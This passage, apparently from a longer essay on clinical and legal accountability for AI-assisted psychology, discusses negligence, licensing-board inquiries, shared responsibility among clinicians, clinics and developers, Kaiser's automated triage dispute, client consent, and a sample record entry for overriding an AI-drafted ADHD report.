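Ethics committees mainly protect participants. US federal rules require them to consider risks, consent and privacy, so a committee would want to know whether clients agreed to have their transcripts analysed and where the transcripts will go. Clinton and colleagues also ask for explicit consent in research, with an opt-in for the use of individual data. The federal rules mention sound research design as a way to minimise risk but set no standard for the accuracy of LLM coding, so a committee could ask about validation but would have no set standard to apply. A biased estimate of hopelessness may also leave the study's clients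 unharmed and affect only later clients whose therapists rely on it.

Clinton and colleagues come closest to requiring validation. Under Principle 8, psychologists should look for evidence that a tool is reliable and valid for the intended population and purpose, and should use it only in exploratory, supportive or research roles if that evidence is insufficient. But this treats research as a safe use for unvalidated tools, when a published finding can influence the treatment of many more people than one clinician sees.

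Authors who report validation may still omit the key comparison between the LLM's coding and people's coding. *Coexistence of AI Nurse and AI-Simulated Patient in Nursing Education* defends its LLM coding partly by noting that two Claude models agreed with each other (kappa 0.742) about as well as human coders did (0.770). These figures do not show whether the models and the people chose the same codes, or whether the models used some codes too often. A journal could require authors to report human and LLM code counts from the same random sample, separately for each group they compare.

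## Who answers when an AI-supported decision causes harm

A researcher who finds that an LLM miscoded her transcripts can publish a correction, possibly before anyone has relied on her results, but a clinical error may harm a patient long before anyone finds it. Suppose the psychologist signs the ADHD report without checking it. The man's doctor trusts the diagnosis and prescribes a stimulant, which makes it even harder for the man to sleep. His depression deepens and he loses his job. Four months later, another psychologist reads the file and sees that the diagnosis had no proper basis.

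The man can ask the first psychologist for an explanation, complain to her licensing board or sue her. If she has an employer, it will probably investigate too.

### Four kinds of accountability

| She answers to | Main question | Typical evidence | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client | What went wrong, and what will she do about it? | The file, her explanation, what she told him about the tool | An apology, a corrected report, a new assessment |
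| The licensing board | Did she practise competently and ethically? | Her records, the AI draft, her answers to investigators | No action, a warning, limits on her licence or its loss |
| A court, in a negligence claim | Did she fall below the expected standard, and did that cause the harm? | Records, expert witnesses, proof of injury | Compensation |
| Her employer | Did she follow its procedures, and were they any good? | Software logs, workloads, training records | Retraining, discipline or new procedures |

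If the doctor had spotted the mistake before prescribing anything, the man would have little to sue over, but the board could still discipline the psychologist for signing a report she had not checked. Even a careful psychologist may owe a client an explanation for a bad outcome that was nobody's fault.

The employer can find out more easily than anyone else that the psychologist had three minutes for each report, but it has the least incentive to do so because it set the limit.

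### Sole or shared responsibility

Professional bodies disagree about how much responsibility psychologists should bear alone. The Australian Psychological Society's summary of its guidelines makes psychologists "solely responsible for all outcomes" when they use AI. Under Principle 4, by Clinton and colleagues, psychologists share accountability for the use and outcomes of AI with others, such as developers, vendors and institutions, but they still "retain accountability for decisions informed or supported by AI tools".

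Both therefore hold the psychologist responsible for signing the ADHD report. They differ on who is responsible for earlier failures, such as the tool regularly mistaking percentiles for T scores or her clinic buying it without testing it. Under the Australian wording, she is responsible for the consequences of those failures too, while under Principle 4 the developer and the clinic share that responsibility.

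When the psychologist alone is responsible, the client knows whom to approach. Clinton and colleagues acknowledge that responsibility can become unclear when several parties are involved, and the vendor, the clinic and the psychologist could each blame the other two. But the psychologist cannot repair the software, and the people who can repair it have less reason to do so if she takes all the blame.

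A professional society can tell its members not to blame the software, but courts and legislatures decide whether a developer owes the client anything. Some US states seem to have moved towards exempting developers from liability. Alex Siegel of ASPPB says that these states hold mental health professionals responsible for their use of AI and "hold the platforms harmless", though he does not name the states.

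Principle 4 is a more convincing account of who contributed to the harm, but many psychologists can't follow it. Under it, they should find out who controls a tool and how its decisions are reviewed, and press for rules that distribute responsibility properly. An employed psychologist can at least ask her clinic who tests the tool and who receives error reports, but one in solo practice has little influence over a large AI company, except by choosing another product.

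### What a licensing board might ask

Licensing boards start with the psychologist because she is the one they license. Ernest Wayde, a psychologist who advises organisations on AI, suggested questions for complaints involving AI in a keynote at ASPPB's April 2026 meeting. They are not a formal standard. As ASPPB reports them, investigators may need to ask:

- Did the service involve AI?
- Did the practitioner review the output and evaluate it critically?
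- Is the clinical documentation accurate and complete?
- Did anyone disclose the use of AI?
- Is there evidence of independent clinical judgment?
- Do any AI-specific standards apply?

ASPPB expects that disclosure, evidence of judgment and AI-specific standards will often be missing. Without those standards, a board would have to apply general ones, such as the duty in Standard 9.09 to take responsibility for interpreting a test.

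For the ADHD report, the second question is easy to answer. The signed report still gives the percentile as the T score, so the psychologist either did not compare it with the printout or did not notice the difference. If she had written a few lines before opening the draft, they would be good evidence of independent judgment.

A psychologist who checks every statement in an AI-drafted report and finds nothing to change signs the same text as one who checks nothing. If the file contains only the final report, investigators cannot tell whether the psychologist checked the draft, and they may judge her by whether the AI was right.

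Knowing about tests may matter more here than knowing about AI. Gabriel Cline, a psychologist on Missouri's licensing committee, told ASPPB that an AI system had repeatedly given him incorrect test results. He noticed the errors because he knew the subject, and might otherwise have accepted them. A licensing board would therefore have reason to ask whether a psychologist could have interpreted the test without the tool.

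### When following wrong advice is negligent

To win a negligence claim, the man would usually have to prove that the psychologist owed him a duty of care, that she breached it, and that the breach caused foreseeable harm. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, explain that English courts do not consider a professional negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of colleagues accepts as proper and that has a logical basis.

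The man's case on this point looks strong, because it would be hard to find responsible psychologists who sign reports without checking the scores against the printout. Causation would be harder to prove, because the doctor made his own decision to prescribe and the man was already depressed and sleeping badly. The man would need evidence that a correct report would have spared him some of what followed. He may also need to show a recognised psychiatric injury, since courts often do not compensate distress alone.

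Holm and colleagues describe a harder case in which a junior doctor in a busy emergency department uses an AI system to diagnose chest pain. Her department tells her to use it, and she believes it is more accurate than the average heart specialist. The system gives a 76 percent probability for one condition, and that condition fits the symptoms, so she starts the treatment. The patient has a much less likely condition, for which that treatment is dangerous.

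Under the usual standard, she is negligent if an emergency specialist would have made the right decision. But Holm and colleagues point out that her working conditions made the mistake more likely, and that overruling the system may feel like overruling a senior colleague on the telephone. They think most professionals who over-rely on a tool in such circumstances are not negligent.

If they are right, accurate tools will mean that fewer clients suffer errors, but those who do will find it harder to get compensation, because the psychologist acted reasonably in following a good tool. A psychologist who accepted an untested LLM's diagnosis could not use this defense, because she had no evidence that the LLM was reliable.

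### When rejecting right advice is negligent

Suppose the clinic's suicide-risk tool flags a client, but the psychologist decides that he is not in danger, and he attempts suicide a week later. The tool's warning proved correct, but that alone does not make her negligent. A court should ask what a competent psychologist would have done with the information available at the time.

Most of this tool's flags are false alarms, so she did not have to assume that he would attempt suicide. If she asked him promptly about suicidal thoughts, took his answers seriously and agreed a safety plan with him, her decision may have been reasonable. If she ignored the flag because he had seemed cheerful at the last session, her defence would be much weaker. Even then, he would have to show that asking would probably have prevented the attempt.

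When a psychologist rejects an AI tool's flag that later proves correct, the evidence is likely to favour the tool. The software records the flag and the time, but her reasons for rejecting it are on record only if she wrote them down. A court also sees that one flag without the many she was right to reject. To protect herself, she may start following every flag, which would subject many clients to unnecessary interventions.

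The lawsuits described in *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, leave these questions open. Five suits by families who blamed chatbots for teenagers' suicides and severe mental health crises were settled in January 2026, so they set no precedent. The families had alleged that the systems did not verify age, had no procedure for passing a crisis to a clinician, and did not notify parents when minors spoke of harming themselves. The suits also concerned chatbots' conversations with young people, not a professional's decision to accept or reject advice.

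### The human as a "moral crumple zone"

All these forms of accountability could be unfair to a psychologist who had little control over the tool. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people in this position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technological system instead.

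One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. It later emerged that managers had known for weeks about a clogged pipe and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

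In Elish's account, the operators made the accident worse, but they were working with misleading information in a room that other people had designed. A psychologist who has three minutes per report and cannot see the test scores is in a similar position. If her clinic answers a complaint by pointing to her signature, it shifts blame from the tool and its own staffing decisions onto her.

The psychologist in the ADHD case has a much weaker excuse, because she had the whole file and could have delayed the report. The objection therefore depends on how far Sterz and colleagues' conditions were met. It also rests on accidents that Elish chose to illustrate the problem, so they do not show how often professionals are unfairly blamed. Some professionals may well escape blame they deserve by claiming that the system misled them.

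### Employers, developers and no-fault compensation

One reply to Elish's objection is to give the organisation its own duties. Holm and colleagues note that a patient in England may be able to sue a hospital both as the employer of a negligent doctor and for failing to provide a safe system of care. The second route would suit a client whose psychologist had three minutes to check the report, because the client could challenge the workload itself.

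California's AB 1979 will require clinics and other health facilities to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider exercises independent clinical judgment whenever AI informs care, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026). A second law, SB 503, will require developers to give clinics information about a tool's training data, performance and foreseeable risks, and will require clinics to monitor the tool for biased effects. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027. How much AB 1979 helps will depend on whether "reasonable steps" include giving providers enough time to exercise independent judgment, or only a policy requiring it.

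Governor Newsom vetoed AB 2575, a bill that dealt with blame more directly. It would have barred employers from retaliating against workers solely for overriding a clinical AI system or relying on it, according to the Medical Board of California (2026). California law already stops developers and clinics from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the California Legislature's *AB2575*. The bill would also have stopped them from arguing that a clinician's failure to override the output was a "superseding cause", meaning one that ends their own liability.

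In a hypothetical case, a client loses $100,000, and a jury finds the developer 40 percent responsible, the clinic 40 percent and the psychologist 20 percent. If each pays its share, the developer owes $40,000. If the developer persuades the court that the psychologist's failure to correct the AI's output was a superseding cause, it owes nothing. The bill would not have made the psychologist blameless, because an April version analysed by the California Legislature still let defendants present evidence of others' share of the fault.

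The California Hospital Association opposed AB 2575, saying it would have prevented hospitals from acting against a worker who overrode a system, even when a patient was harmed. Newsom objected that the "solely based on" test was impractical and that the state's labor commissioner lacks the medical expertise to judge such disputes. These objections to the employment rules are reasonable, but they have little bearing on the rule on superseding causes. After the veto, a developer in California still cannot defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm, but it can try to argue that the clinician should have caught the error.

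Another option is to hold the developer liable for a defective product. The client would have to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the developer was negligent. Holm and colleagues think this could work for systematic errors, such as a tool that regularly misclassifies one group of patients. It works less well for isolated errors, because every tool makes some mistakes, so a mistake alone does not show a defect. Comparing the tool with a rival may not help. Two systems that each identify 97 percent of patients correctly may fail on different patients, so a tool is not necessarily defective because its rival got a particular case right.

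Holm and colleagues also warn that some legal systems may not treat software as a product. The European Union has since settled this with a directive that counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. But if the psychologist used a general chatbot whose terms exclude diagnosis, its developer would probably argue that she was at fault and that the product was not defective.

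Holm and colleagues prefer no-fault compensation. The client would show that the outcome was unexpected and harmful, and a fund would pay without deciding who was to blame. They suggest that the state, developers and manufacturers could contribute to the fund, which could recover money from a developer whose design had failed. New Zealand has had a general no-fault scheme for personal injury since 1974. Injured patients there cannot sue for damages. Instead, they apply to a public body, which gathers the evidence and issues a decision they can appeal.

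The main drawbacks are cost and weaker deterrence. Reforms in 2005 gave more New Zealand patients access to compensation but raised the scheme's cost. A further problem for psychology is that the scheme generally covers mental injury only if it follows a physical injury, certain crimes or a traumatic event at work. A client whose depression worsened after a wrong diagnosis might get nothing, so a fund for AI errors in psychology would have to cover mental harm explicitly.

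No-fault compensation would also leave the psychologist with some of the blame for failures she had little control over. The client would not have to prove who was at fault, but a licensing board would still examine the psychologist and not the software. She would be better protected if the board also had to consider how much time and information her employer gave her.

### Kaiser's automated triage

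The dispute about Kaiser Permanente's screening tool raises a different problem, because there may be no clinician to blame. The National Union of Healthcare Workers (2026) says in its complaint of July 20, 2026, that licensed clinicians used to triage Kaiser's new patients in Northern California by telephone. They spent 10 to 15 minutes with each patient, asked about self-harm and made a preliminary diagnosis. Since 2023, patients who think they have anxiety or depression have been able to fill in an online questionnaire instead.

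The questionnaire has up to 15 questions, eight from the PHQ-9 and seven from the GAD-7, a standard anxiety questionnaire. It omits the PHQ-9 question about thoughts of death or self-harm. The opening page tells people thinking of harming themselves to call their local clinic. The union's main evidence is four completed questionnaires from April to June.

| Depression score (maximum 24) | Anxiety score (maximum 21) | Recommendation |
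|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Stress support, self-care apps or classes, with the option of contacting a clinic |
| 7 | 7 | Virtual therapy with an outside company |
| 14 | 13 | Virtual therapy with the same company |
| 24 | 21 | Virtual therapy with another company, or therapy with Kaiser |

According to the union, the recommendations appeared within seconds. The person with the highest possible scores was not told how soon the first appointment would be. For the person with the lowest, the questionnaire ended after four questions. Those four form an established short screening test, but people with depression often play down their symptoms, as the Kaiser therapist and union negotiator Ilana Marcucci-Morris points out in CalMatters' *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026). Someone who does so might get a list of apps after four answers.

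Kaiser disputes the union's account. In CBS News' *Kaiser mental health workers bring contract fight over AI*, a spokesperson says that therapists and union representatives contributed to the tool, that it is only one way to get care, and that every screen shows a number to reach a live person. The company also says that clinical decisions "remain with licensed health care professionals". It has proposed a joint committee on AI to the union, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Kaiser faces complaint over automated behavioral health triage system*.

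An earlier Kaiser blog post said that a health professional reviews patients' answers and that patients receive a response within four hours. This is hard to reconcile with the union's screenshots, although they do not rule out that a clinician reviews the answers after the automatic recommendation.

It may not matter whether the tool counts as AI, because the California law that the union cites applies to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" that a health plan uses to decide whether care is medically necessary. Under the law, such a tool must not replace a provider's decision. The main question is therefore whether the questionnaire makes a clinical decision or only points patients to services. Kaiser's position is easier to defend if a patient knows she can call a clinician instead. If she simply follows the recommendation, the tool has in practice chosen her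 first treatment.

Four questionnaires can show how the tool responds to certain scores, but not how many patients it has harmed. Marcucci-Morris says patients now reach her with more severe symptoms, but this is one therapist's impression during a contract dispute. The state regulators could ask for the logs that would show whether and when clinicians reviewed answers.

If the tool sent a patient to an app and the patient later came to serious harm, Kaiser would have to say which licensed professional had decided on that referral. If nobody had, Kaiser should answer for the recommendation. Otherwise the blame could easily fall on the therapist who sees the patient two weeks later, because hers may be the first clinician's name in the record.

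### What the client should know and may refuse

A client can't hold anyone accountable for a tool he doesn't know about. In the ADHD case, the psychologist should have told the man before the assessment which tool she wanted to use, and that it would draft the report from his scores and her notes. The Australian Psychological Society also expects psychologists to explain how a tool stores the client's data, who can access the data, what the privacy risks are, and that the client can withdraw consent. Clinton and colleagues recommend explaining the tool's limitations as well. The psychologist should therefore have said that the tool might leave things out or invent them, and that she would check the draft herself.

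If the client refuses, the psychologist should not use the tool for that purpose, according to Cline. She would write the report herself, and he should get the same care. If he consents, he can withdraw later, but that does not recall a report his doctor already has. Gemma Sharp, who led the work on the Australian guidelines, says clients are "almost too willing" to consent, so psychologists may need to slow down and return to the subject at later sessions.

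A right to refuse gives patients little protection if they feel that refusing would let their therapist down. Kaiser uses an AI scribe to record some appointments and must get patients' consent first. Some clinicians say patients may feel compelled to agree because Kaiser presents the scribe as a way to reduce therapists' workloads, according to SFist's *SF Supervisors Hold Hearing on Kaiser’s Push to Expand AI Use* (2026). A fairer explanation would start with the risks and benefits to the patient and include what happens if he declines.

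Consent to the tool does not excuse careless review. If the psychologist later finds that the ADHD report was wrong, she should promptly tell the man what the error was and how it happened, correct the report and contact his doctor, without waiting to see whether he complains.

### A sample record entry for an override

The psychologist's best protection in any of these inquiries is a short note written at the time of the decision, because a note written after a complaint arrives will be much less convincing. Siegel advises psychologists to document how they select and use AI products, and the Australian guidelines require them to identify AI-produced content clearly in the record.

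She should record briefly what she checked when she accepts an output too. If only overrides need a written reason, accepting the draft will always be less work. For the ADHD draft, the entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool and version | [Product name, model and version], used on October 12, 2026 with the client's written consent. I have saved the original draft in the file. |
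| Output | The draft diagnosed ADHD. It gave omission errors as T = 69 and stated that teachers found him restless from his first years at school. |
| Evidence checked | Test printout: T = 55, 69th percentile. Questionnaires: six of nine inattention symptoms, PHQ-9 score 14. My interview notes: about four hours' sleep a night since his father died in the spring, and no information about childhood. |
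| Decision | I did not accept the diagnosis. I corrected the score, deleted the statement about teachers, and added his sleep and bereavement. The report says that ADHD is possible but not established. |
| Reason | I have no evidence of symptoms before age 12. Depression, grief and lack of sleep could each explain his poor concentration. I will ask for school records, speak to a relative if he agrees, and consider retesting him when he is sleeping better. |
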